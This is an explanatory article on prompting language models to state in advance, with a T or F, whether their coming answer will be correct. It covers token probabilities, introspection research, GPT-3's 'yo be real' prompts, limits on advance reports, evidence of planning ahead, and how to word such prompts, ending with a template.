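# Asking a language model whether it is confident in what it is about to write

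## What the question asks of the model

Users can ask a language model how confident it is before it answers. In the simplest version, the user tells the model to write T if it is confident in the text it is about to produce and F if it is not, and then to produce the text. The letter is an advance report, meaning that the model states its confidence before writing the text. In an after-answer report, the model states its confidence once the answer is in view. Both belong to the study of metacognition, psychology's word for the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys how far language models have that ability and finds that the research is sparse and fragmented, with no agreed definition of metacognition.

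An advance report is partly of practical interest because it is very short, and a program could act on it before generating a full answer, for instance by searching the web or passing the question to a stronger model. This only works if the report carries some information about the answer that follows.

TriviaQA is a large collection of trivia questions with short, checked answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives as a sample the question of which city David Soul comes from. Suppose a user puts this question to a model and tells it to write T before its answer if it is confident in the answer it is about to give, and F if it is not. The model writes T and then "Chicago". Soul, an actor, did come from Chicago, so the T was correct. A T followed by "Los Angeles" would have been overconfident, and an F followed by "Chicago" would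 have been underconfident. One case proves little, because a model that wrote T before every answer would also have got this one right. Experimenters therefore ask hundreds of questions and look at the overall pattern of letters and answers.

Published experiments vary the format. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a percentage, with the instruction "Do not solve it at all, simply reflect on your confidence". It then sent each question again as a new prompt to get the answer. Park and colleagues also use separate conversations, asking the model in one to say yes or no to whether it knows the answer, and in the other to answer the question. In the T-or-F version, the model gives its letter and its answer in a single reply, so the letter is already in the text when it writes the answer.

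### How the model produces the letter

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. A common name may be a single token, while a router's interface name such as ge-0/0/10, an example from *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), may take several. To produce each token, the network runs once over all the text so far, including the instruction and the question. This run, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

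Each probability is conditional on everything before it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z_i$ for the $i$-th token of the reply and $z_{<i}$ for the tokens that precede it, as *IUQ* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in long answers, does. The probability of a whole reply of $n$ tokens is then

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid z_{<i}, x).$$

In the example above, the letter T is $z_1$. The model generates it the same way as any other token, then generates the tokens of "Chicago" conditional on it.

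The printed letter does not show how much probability the model gave each answer. The model might print T after giving T a probability of 0.72 and F 0.18, with the rest spread over tokens such as a line break, or after giving them 0.99 and 0.01. Anyone with access to the probabilities can tell these cases apart by dividing the probability of T by the sum for T and F. The result, P(T), is 0.8 in the first case. Park and colleagues compute the same ratio for Yes and No.

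Sampling also gives a meaning to the chance of being right on one particular question. Draw ten answers about David Soul at a temperature above zero, and if seven of them are "Chicago", the model's success rate on that question is 0.7. A single draw can mislead badly about this. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that wrote "D" in reply to a multiple-choice question with practically all its probability on that token. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, and the right answer was B. (If nothing else had changed, a token that probable would have come up nearly every time, so the samples presumably used a looser setting or followed different text.)

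During a forward pass, the network produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. These numbers encode what the network has computed about the text up to that point. The hidden state at the end of the question, when the model has processed all of it and written nothing, matters especially for advance reports. *No Answer Needed* takes its readings at this point, in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, to look for signs of whether the coming answer will be correct.

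The model cannot look up its own probabilities. Each forward pass ends by producing them, but only the sampled token goes back in as text. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model might still have access to an internal signal correlated with them. An advance report can serve as a reading of the model's own state only if such a signal exists and influences the letter the model gives.

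### Three things "confident" can mean

The phrase "confident in the text" in the instruction is ambiguous. The confidence could be about wording (whether the model can tell which words it is going to write), truth (whether the claim in those words will be correct), or ability (whether the model can do what the user wants).

How confident a model is in its next words can differ greatly from how likely those words are to be true. If a model is asked to name any city, its probability may be spread over Paris, Tokyo, Lagos and many more, so it cannot reliably predict which name it will write, yet almost any name will be right. If it is asked what colour makes a bull charge, a model trained on text full of the popular belief may put nearly all its probability on "red", which is wrong because bulls respond to the movement of the cape. TruthfulQA, which *Reliability Check* (2023) describes as adversarial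 questions from 38 topics, tests whether models imitate false human answers like this one. A model can also concentrate its probability on a wrong answer when no popular misconception is involved. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), a model of 3 billion parameters misclassified the word "bug" in a software context with low entropy, which means that its probability was concentrated on few options.

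Token probabilities are also a poor guide to truth because a model can state one fact in several ways. It might write "Chicago" or "He came from Chicago", and its probability is divided among the phrasings even if it would give the same fact every time. Lin, Hilton and Evans pointed out in 2022 that the token probabilities of models like GPT-3 express uncertainty over how to word a claim.

Confidence about ability differs from confidence about truth because there may be no claim yet to be confident about. With a trivia question, the model can either produce the fact or not, so the two kinds of confidence are nearly the same. With a logic puzzle, the model has to reason its way to an answer over many tokens, so reporting confidence in advance means predicting how that reasoning will go. Some tasks, such as writing a limerick, have no true answer, but a model can still fail at them.

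Kale's results suggest that the difference matters in practice, though they don't show a clear pattern. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher advance rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66 on trivia, 0.50 on mathematics and 0.77 on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 scored 0.57, 0.72 and 0.68. Given the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than guessing on mathematics, which was GPT-5.4's best domain.

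Most experiments, including these, compare the model's stated confidence with whether its answers were right, so they measure confidence about truth or ability. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) comes closer to measuring confidence about wording. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request and then responded to it in a fresh context, with 300 requests in all. Gondil scored the predictions with d′, which measures how well a report separates two kinds of case, regardless of how readily the model says yes in general. A score of zero is chance, and Park and colleagues treat about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect. Gondil's models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also appear in Park and colleagues' trivia experiment, where their d′ scores for predicting which questions they would get right were 0.94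 and 0.95.

The gap in scores probably overstates how much better models predict their own conduct than their own errors. Many requests are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, so the model's response to them is easy to predict. Gondil found that the scores dropped substantially for requests near the boundary.

A model that writes either T or F before naming a city could be following a defensible reading of the instruction. Unless the question specifies which kind of confidence is meant, nobody can say which letter is wrong.

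### What it takes to reflect internal uncertainty

Even if the letters correlate with whether the answers are right, they reflect uncertainty inside the model only if two further conditions hold. The letter must vary with some state of the model that bears on the answer it is about to write, and that state must cause the variation.

A model's report of its confidence before it answers could agree with its internal state without depending on that state. The report might instead follow the length of the question or the obscurity of its subject, and it would be accurate enough as long as these varied with the model's state. A car's trip counter has the same limitation as a measure of fuel. On an ordinary journey, a driver can estimate the remaining fuel from the distance travelled, but if someone siphons off half the tank, the counter won't register the loss as a fuel gauge would.

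Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction between accuracy and grounding. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard network design) only because its training included that description. The statement is accurate, but the model didn't examine its architecture to produce it. A report of a property is grounded if, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) puts it, "changing that property would change the report". An experimenter can test this by changing a hidden state directly and observing whether the report changes too.

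Neither requirement depends on the answer being right. Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy, from what they call faithful calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty. A model that firmly favours "red" for the bull and writes T first has reported its state faithfully, but the user still gets a wrong answer marked T.

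Researchers disagree about whether a causal link of this kind is enough to call a report introspective. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, say it is, provided the report is accurate. One of their cases is a model that inferred its own sampling temperature from text it had just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that any outsider could have made the inference from the same text. A similar objection applies to a report made in advance. No answer exists yet for an outsider to read, but a second model could judge from the question how hard it will be to answer. Park and colleagues note that people do something similar when they report low confidence about questions that merely look difficult.

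*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets an even stricter standard. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold would detect tampering through a valid causal path, but it would not monitor its own state in any interesting sense. This distinction matters a good deal for the claim that a model knows its own internal states. It hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the next answer, because a reliable threshold rule would be enough for that.

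### The "yo be real" prompts

People have given models a set phrase for flagging trouble since at least 2020, when OpenAI had just opened GPT-3 to a first group of users. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. In July of that year, an early user named Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a blog post in which the model did well on ordinary facts but answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. It wrote that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 had trouble saying that a question was nonsense or that it didn't know the answer.

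Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the prompt was at fault. Lacker's examples had shown only sensible questions with straight answers, and GPT-3 had continued that pattern. Cammarata added a short introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two nonsense questions as examples, and GPT-3 began to give that reply.

Arram Sabeti, who tested the idea further in the blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, was surprised that it worked. Changing a few sentences, with no further training, had revealed an ability the model seemed to lack. Asked again about the bonks, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of 35.91%, about twice that of the next most likely option, "A", which would have led into "A quoit has two bonks." With a longer list of examples, the model flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and let 29 of 36 sensible ones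 through.

GPT-3 wrongly called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because both of the example questions that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed the error. GPT-3 also answered "yo be real" to half of the questions that made sense but that it had no way to answer, such as what the password to Larry Page's email is. It was using the phrase both for nonsense and for questions it couldn't answer, and perhaps also for questions that were merely odd, a possibility Davis (2022) later tested.

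Other users put a rating such as "remote" or "highly likely" before GPT-3's answer, which is closer to the T or F. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate in advance whether they knew an answer. This is harder than replying "yo be real" to a nonsense question, because the nonsense is already in the question, while a T is about text the model has yet to write.

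## Why confidence is hard to judge before the text is written

The correct confidence changes between an advance report and an after-answer report because the model writes its answer in between. Suppose a model that gets the question about David Soul writes the correct answer, "Chicago", in 70% of samples, "Los Angeles" in 20% and "New York" in 10%. Before it writes anything, its confidence should be 0.7. If it then writes "Los Angeles", its confidence should drop to zero, even though 0.7 was right beforehand.

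### Two different quantities

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a complete answer and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes that answer. Let $c(y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Before an answer exists, the right confidence is the success rate,

$$s(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, c(y).$$

The sum runs over every answer the model might write, so it adds up the probabilities of all the correct ones, including different phrasings of the same fact. Once the model has written a particular answer $y$, the relevant quantity is

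$$P\big(c(y) = 1 \mid x, y\big),$$

the probability that this one answer is correct. Someone who knows where Soul came from will put it at 1 or 0. Someone who doesn't may put it anywhere in between, but either way the answers that the model might have written instead no longer count. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train models to give both kinds of report and draw the same distinction. In their version, the second probability also takes account of any reasoning the model wrote on the way to its answer.

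When the letter and the answer are in the same reply, the probabilities in the sum are conditional on the letter, so the success rate could be slightly different after a T than after an F.

Estimating $s(x)$ from samples takes a lot of compute, and the estimate is still rough. If the true success rate is 0.7, ten draws will contain exactly seven correct answers only about 27% of the time. The estimate also applies only to one model with one set of sampling settings. Finlay and colleagues point out that it measures how often that model succeeds, which is different from how hard the question is in itself.

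The model has to produce T or F in a single forward pass, before the software has sampled any part of the answer. It has no draws to count, so to produce a good letter it has to estimate the whole sum before any of the terms has appeared in the text.

### A ceiling on advance reports

Even if a model chose each letter using its exact success rate on the question, some letters would be wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions correctly in every sample, another 100 in half its samples, and a last 100 in none. It writes T before each answer in the first group and F before each in the last, and all 200 letters are correct. In the middle group, whichever letter it writes will match the answer that follows about half the time. The total is about 250 correct letters out of 300, or 83%. A perfect judge of the finished answers would score 100%, because each answer in the middle group is already either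 right or wrong when it is judged.

For a question with success rate $s$, the best advance report is T if $s$ is above one half and F if it is below, and this report is right with probability $\max(s, 1-s)$. The highest expected accuracy on a set of questions is the average of this probability over the set. Advance reports that are right 80% of the time might therefore be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how many of the questions have success rates near one half.

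Calibration has no such ceiling. If the same model could write a percentage, it would write 100, 50 and 0 for the three groups, and its ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, would be zero. Its AUROC would be 0.94 rather than a perfect 1, because it would give 50 to both right and wrong answers in the middle group.

Mixed outcomes like those in the middle group are common, at least for some kinds of behaviour. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses to each prompt from four open models that reason in text before answering. The prompts tested conduct, such as whether the model refuses a request or takes the user's side in a quarrel, rather than factual accuracy. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes.

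Random sampling is the only thing that limits the accuracy of a perfect advance report. At temperature zero, every success rate is either 0 or 1, so a perfect report would be right every time. But the report would be no easier to produce, because the model would still have to anticipate in one pass what all the later passes will compute. A short trivia answer might need three or four more passes, while a worked solution might need several hundred, each building on the tokens before it.

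Four tokens are enough to cause trouble. Imagine that a user asks for the birth year of an obscure botanist, and that the model writes years one digit at a time. It gives "1" a probability of 0.99 and then "8" a probability of 0.97, because it has good reason to place the botanist in the nineteenth century. It then gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and, after that, "7" a probability of 0.3. The probability of the whole year is

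$$0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \approx 0.17.$$

If the botanist was born in 1847, the success rate is 0.17, and the correct advance report is F. But the model is almost certain of the first token it will write after the letter, so a report based on that certainty would be badly overconfident. The uncertainty is in the last two digits, and the model computes their probabilities only after it has written the first two.

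### Commitment to early tokens

A language model has to continue from each token it writes, even if that token makes the sentence hard to finish truthfully. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the". "Smallest" is a plausible next word because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. But the March 2023 version of GPT-4 continued "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because Pluto is one of the two largest dwarf planets. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the sentence could truthfully say Pluto is the smallest body ever classified as a planet. This is also false, because astronomers in the early nineteenth century classified the much smaller Ceres as a planet.

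Another example is Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. If a model writes that the town is in "the republic of", it can no longer finish with Morocco, which is a kingdom, so it finishes with Niger. A model can also begin a sentence about the town's population without having a figure to end it with, and then it has to guess.

Azaria and Mitchell give two further reasons why a model may write something false that it could later recognise as false. One is that sampling sometimes picks an improbable token. The other is that a false statement can be the most likely reply when the true ones split the probability between them. Suppose there are seven ways to word the truth, each with a probability of 0.1, and one false statement with a probability of 0.3. The false statement is then the most likely single reply, even though the model would write something true 70% of the time. Their evidence that later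 recognition is possible comes from a small classifier they trained on the hidden states of two models. It sorted statements into true and false with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find the tokens that settle a reply's final answer. They had GPT-3.5 write a reply that reasoned step by step. At each token of the reply, they substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. The researchers could then plot how likely each final answer was at every point in the reply, and use a statistical model to look for sudden jumps. Analysing one reply took about a million tokens, so they tested only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

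One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first part of the reply, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and from there nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. An estimate made at the first token gives about 40% confidence, and one made at the last token gives about 100%, even though the most likely answer had changed from right to wrong in between. The later estimate reflects only how likely the model was to answer Mia Sara.

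The share of replies with at least one such jump was 63% for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for multiple-choice knowledge questions, about 30% for two sets of mathematics problems, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. Some of the tokens involved looked trivial. In one mathematics problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

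Smaller experiments on models newer than GPT-3.5 have found similar forks. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2 3B a problem about the profit on a book, where the correct answer was a 3% profit. When the model wrote that it would now calculate the "loss", the most likely outcome switched to a 3% loss. Kortukov and colleagues describe two responses to the same request, one beginning with "Okay" and the other with "Alright". After the first sentence, the chance that the model would comply was 70% in the "Okay" response and 40% in the "Alright" response.

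A model can be uncertain about which token to write even when the choice has no effect on the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's". Researchers have to let the model continue from each option to tell such cases from real forks, where the choice does affect the outcome. Real forks are also hard to spot by eye. In competition mathematics, the most frequent branching points in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) were variables, digits and signs such as "=" and "−".

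An advance report comes before all of these forks. When the model writes its letter, the choice between "Mia" and "Robin" is still open, so the letter can reflect only the odds. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, whereas a model's content is determined as it writes. For example, a person who means to tell a story about a hotel and says "hole" by accident will probably correct the slip, while a model may go on to tell a story about a hole. If models had no plan at all, an advance report could draw only on the question.

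### Evidence that models look ahead

The argument so far implies that advance reports are difficult and that their accuracy has a ceiling, but not that they can't be useful. In the example with 300 questions, the ceiling was 83%, while a model that wrote T every time would score only 50%. A model also doesn't need to work out its words in advance to estimate its success rate, just as a swimmer can judge whether she will finish two kilometres without rehearsing every stroke.

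A language model can look ahead even though it generates one token at a time. Each forward pass outputs probabilities for only the next token, but the hidden states it computes can also contain information about later tokens, and later passes can use those states.

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead comes from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" in the model's hidden states at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model had been preparing for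 "rabbit" from the start of the line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, who describe and extend the experiment in *What's the plan?* (2026), caution that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outsiders can't reproduce because the model is closed.

Their own experiments used 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and covered both rhymes and ordinary questions. They took questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and computed the average difference between the hidden states at the end of the two kinds of question. Adding this difference to the hidden state at the end of an "eye" question made the model more likely to answer "heart", and more likely to write "a" instead of "an" first. This happened in all 23 models. Some information about the coming answer is evidently present at the end of the question, where a model must choose between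 T and F. But the answers were single nouns, only a word or two away.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers often use the word "planning" too loosely. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) could predict its tokens far in advance, but the model wouldn't be planning. They count a model as planning only if it has a hidden representation that causes it to produce a later word and also shapes the text before that word. They tested models on the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the coming word "accountant". Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and it did worse when the researchers switched off the features representing the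 planned word. The larger models rhymed more than half the time when writing couplets, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

This is a stricter standard than an advance report has to meet. Information about the coming answer has to influence the letter, but it doesn't have to shape the words before the answer.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether hidden states contain information about later tokens and whether the model uses it. They first trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guesses based on token frequency. They then trained probes on couplets to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. These probes did far better, especially in the larger models.

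To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui copied hidden states from one couplet into another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in the large models. They seem to get the rhyme from that word when they generate the rhyming word, so they don't depend on a plan at the line break, even though a probe can read the rhyme there.

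The study covers three model families and one very specific task. The copying experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each setting, so the 63% could plausibly be anything from 48% to 78%. For ordinary text, the linear probe was trained on 1,000 passages and could have missed information stored in a more complicated form. Still, the negative result suggests that models don't generally store the wording of their next sentence in a readable form.

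A model may be able to report its confidence in advance without having planned its exact words, because broader features of the reply could be enough. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that, before a reasoning model had written any of its reasoning, probes could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it would decide to call an external tool. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) studied something closer to uncertainty. They sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B for each of 500,000 prompts and averaged the hidden states over each answer. They then trained separate networks to use the prompt's hidden states alone to forecast these averages and how much they would vary between samples. On new prompts from the same collection, the correlation between forecast and actual variation was 0.69 or 0.83, depending on the type of network. On two other collections, it was between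 0.61 and 0.68.

A model's states before it answers therefore contain much information about how varied its answers will be. But hidden states can vary with an answer's wording as well as its factual content, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. He and Jiralerspong also found that the states of an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the average answer states of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own states did, so much of the forecast may depend on features of the prompt that any capable model would detect.

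Zur and colleagues found some sign that Llama's hidden states contain information specific to that model about its final answer, although only partway through its reasoning. They trained probes to predict how likely each final answer was. Probes on Llama's own hidden states had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes on the states of a different model that had read the same text. The comparison used ten questions.

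Kortukov and colleagues also used probes partway through the reasoning, and these predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on finished answers, which learned to recognise behaviour already in the text, were much worse at predicting behaviour still to come. If the same holds for errors, a model could be good at recognising a wrong answer it has already written but poor at predicting one.

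## Writing the question

A model's hidden states may contain information about the answer it is about to write, but if the question is badly worded, the letter it replies with can have little to do with that information. The writer has to choose what the model should judge, how it may reply, whether it may reason first, and whether the answer follows in the same conversation.

### Naming the target

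"Write T if you are confident" doesn't specify what the model should be confident about, which could be wording, truth or ability, or how confident it should be. "Write T if your answer will be correct" settles only the first question. A model with a 70% chance of being right could reasonably write either letter unless the prompt sets a threshold. "More likely than not to be correct" sets it at 50%. A user who would lose a lot from a wrong answer can ask for "at least 90% likely" instead.

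To get a numerical report, *LLM Microscope* (2025) asks the model for its "confidence in your ability to generate the correct answer". This wording also suits problems that the model would have to reason through. For a task like writing a limerick, the prompt has to name something checkable, such as five lines with the right rhymes.

The word "your" may raise confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence after an answer was given, with the same answer appearing either as the model's own or as supplied by the user. Models were more confident when it appeared as their own. An advance report can't avoid this effect, because it is always about the model's own answer.

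### Choosing the replies

T and F are short and easy to read, but they are ambiguous if the question is itself true-or-false, because a T could then be the answer to that question. Yes and no have the same problem with yes-or-no questions.

Park and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no answer because it is less ambiguous than a rating, and because people using graded scales tend to choose ratings near the middle. But models differ greatly in how readily they say yes. In the paper's trivia experiment, the share of yes answers ranged from 15% for Llama3.2 3B to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. The Llama model answered 54% of the questions correctly, so it said no to many questions it could answer.

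A third option, "don't know", can mean that the model doesn't know the answer, which is the same as answering F, or that it can't tell whether it would be right. If the model writes "don't know" instead of an answer, there is also no answer to grade. Park and colleagues put the option in a separate prompt, where the model either answers or says it doesn't know, and check whether its choice agrees with its yes-or-no report.

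A confidence rating from 0 to 100 is less informative than it looks, because models mostly use a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for an answer and then a confidence rating. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those. In every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0 to 100 did, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2. A scale from 0 to 5 did worst.

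Named categories are another option. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and prints the range of probabilities next to each. If the user can see token probabilities, T or F is probably the best choice, because P(T) shows the degree of confidence, which the letter alone does not. Otherwise, 0 to 20 is a reasonable default.

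### Reasoning before the letter

A model that reasons before it replies may work out the answer in its reasoning and then judge that draft. Its confidence letter would come before the answer in the visible reply, but the model would have chosen it after drafting the answer.

This is easy to miss with current models, which often think at length before writing anything the user sees. *Darmok* (2026) describes a system for solving cryptic crosswords that prompts Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 for an answer and a confidence rating. Moving the answer from the end of the reply to the beginning did not detectably change accuracy, presumably because both models had already reached an answer while thinking.

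To get a real advance report, the user has to turn off the model's thinking, if the provider allows it, and limit the reply to a single letter. An instruction such as Kale's "Do not solve it at all" helps, but the user can't confirm that the model obeyed if its reasoning is hidden.

Letting the model reason doesn't reliably improve its report either. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that calibration was worse when models rated an answer together with the reasoning behind it than when they saw only the answer's letter. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that too much reasoning made calibration worse. In one *Darmok* test, Gemini took between 90 and 180 seconds over 55 clues, got 38% of them right, and stated a median confidence of 99. Reasoning also uses up most of the time and money that an advance report is supposed to save.

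### Asking in the same conversation

Asking for the letter and the answer in one reply takes a single request, and the letter applies to the answer the model then gives. But the model writes that answer as a continuation of text that includes the letter. After an F, it might hedge, refuse or make less of an attempt, which would make the F look justified.

The best-known evidence that such words matter comes from older models. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put 50 expressions between a question and its answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and let the model continue. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 40% of the time after expressions of certainty and 47% after expressions of doubt. On TriviaQA, it scored 63% with nothing added, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's".

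Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in text of the kind used to train such models. On question-and-answer sites, phrases like "I'm sure" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, while phrases like "It could be" were about twice as common in answers. People who write "I'm sure" on these sites are often asking for help ("I'm sure it's a simple error"), and GPT-3 may have learned this association. Much of the effect came from verbs that presuppose that what follows is true, as in "We realize it's", so it may not apply to a single letter.

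It didn't carry over fully even to a later version of GPT-3. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tried two certain and two doubtful expressions on text-davinci-003 and found little difference in accuracy between them. The expressions did change many individual answers. After an expression was added, the model gave a consistent answer 83% to 90% of the time when its original answer was right, but only 33% to 48% of the time when it was wrong. An expression could therefore change one wrong answer to another without affecting accuracy. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) inserted similar words into statements given to Gemma 3 models and found inconsistent effects on calibration. In two of the models, "certainly" reduced overconfidence.

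Tests on recent models suggest that merely asking for confidence does little harm. In *Darmok*, 96% to 99% of answers were the same with and without the request, among clues that a model completed both ways. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) added a line requesting confidence to three classification tasks. Across 48 combinations of model and task, accuracy changed by a median of 0.2 percentage points, but by as much as 11.4 in one case. These experiments test the request rather than the letter, and the crossword models had finished reasoning before they wrote a rating.

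Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how a statement of confidence affects a model's decision to seek help. They took reasoning that a model had already produced, appended either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer.", and let the model continue. It could then answer or call a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the doubtful sentence led to more tool calls than the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was 53 to 70 points in two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. The extra calls were barely more likely than random ones to be for questions the models couldn't answer alone. The study didn't measure accuracy, but it shows that a statement of confidence can strongly affect what a model does next, even if the statement has no basis.

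None of these experiments inserts a T or F on its own. Anyone who can supply the start of a model's reply can test this by giving the model the same questions with a T already written, with an F already written, and with neither. Suppose accuracy is 62% after a supplied T and 54% after a supplied F. Then, even if the model picked its letters at random in ordinary use, its answers would be about eight points more accurate after a T than after an F.

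### Asking in a separate conversation

Park and colleagues use a separate conversation to keep the letter out of the answer's context. But the report is then about a run that may differ from the one that produces the answer.

Some of the difference is sampling noise, which the experimenter can average out by drawing several answers to each question and comparing the model's stated confidence with its success rate.

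Differences between the prompts are a bigger problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability five open models assigned to the same answers after different instructions. On average, the probability per token was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer by asking for a best guess and its probability. A bare question probably invites a full sentence, which would make a short answer unlikely. Most of the shift in their comparison of confidence measures came from the instruction, not from the position of the answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that the stated confidence models gave the same piece of reasoning also varied with what else was in the prompt.

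The two conversations should therefore share as much as possible, including system instructions, settings and any earlier messages. If the question comes up partway through a long exchange, the user can copy the exchange up to that point and ask for the letter in one copy and the answer in the other.

### A template

The following prompt asks for a letter in a separate conversation.

> You will see a question. Do not answer it and do not work it out. Judge whether the answer you would give, in a few words and without looking anything up, would be correct. Saying that you don't know counts as incorrect. Write T if your answer is more likely than not to be correct, and F otherwise. Write one letter and nothing else.
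>
> Question: [question]

The matching prompt for the answer is:

> Answer the question in a few words, without looking anything up. If you are unsure, give your best guess.
>
> Question: [question]

The request for a best guess matters because if the model declines to answer, the experimenter can't tell whether it could have been right. To get the letter and the answer in one reply, the user can remove "Do not answer it and do not work it out" and end the instructions with "Write the letter on the first line and your answer on the second, whichever letter you wrote."

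### Checking the wording

A good first check is to include a few questions the model surely can answer, such as the capital of France, and a few it surely can't, such as which eight-digit number the user wrote on a slip of paper. If the model writes T for both kinds, it is not using the letters as intended. These questions should stay out of the final score because they are so easy to tell apart that they would inflate it.

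If the prompt includes worked examples, half should have T and half F, in mixed order, and the type of question should give no clue to the letter. In the "yo be real" prompt, the word "How" gave such a clue. The F examples should be questions that the model being tested gets wrong, so the experimenter has to collect its answers first. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the ratings shown in examples affected both task performance and how well stated confidence followed the models' token probabilities. They also found that adding remarks such as praise or criticism could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to those probabilities, so such remarks are best left out.

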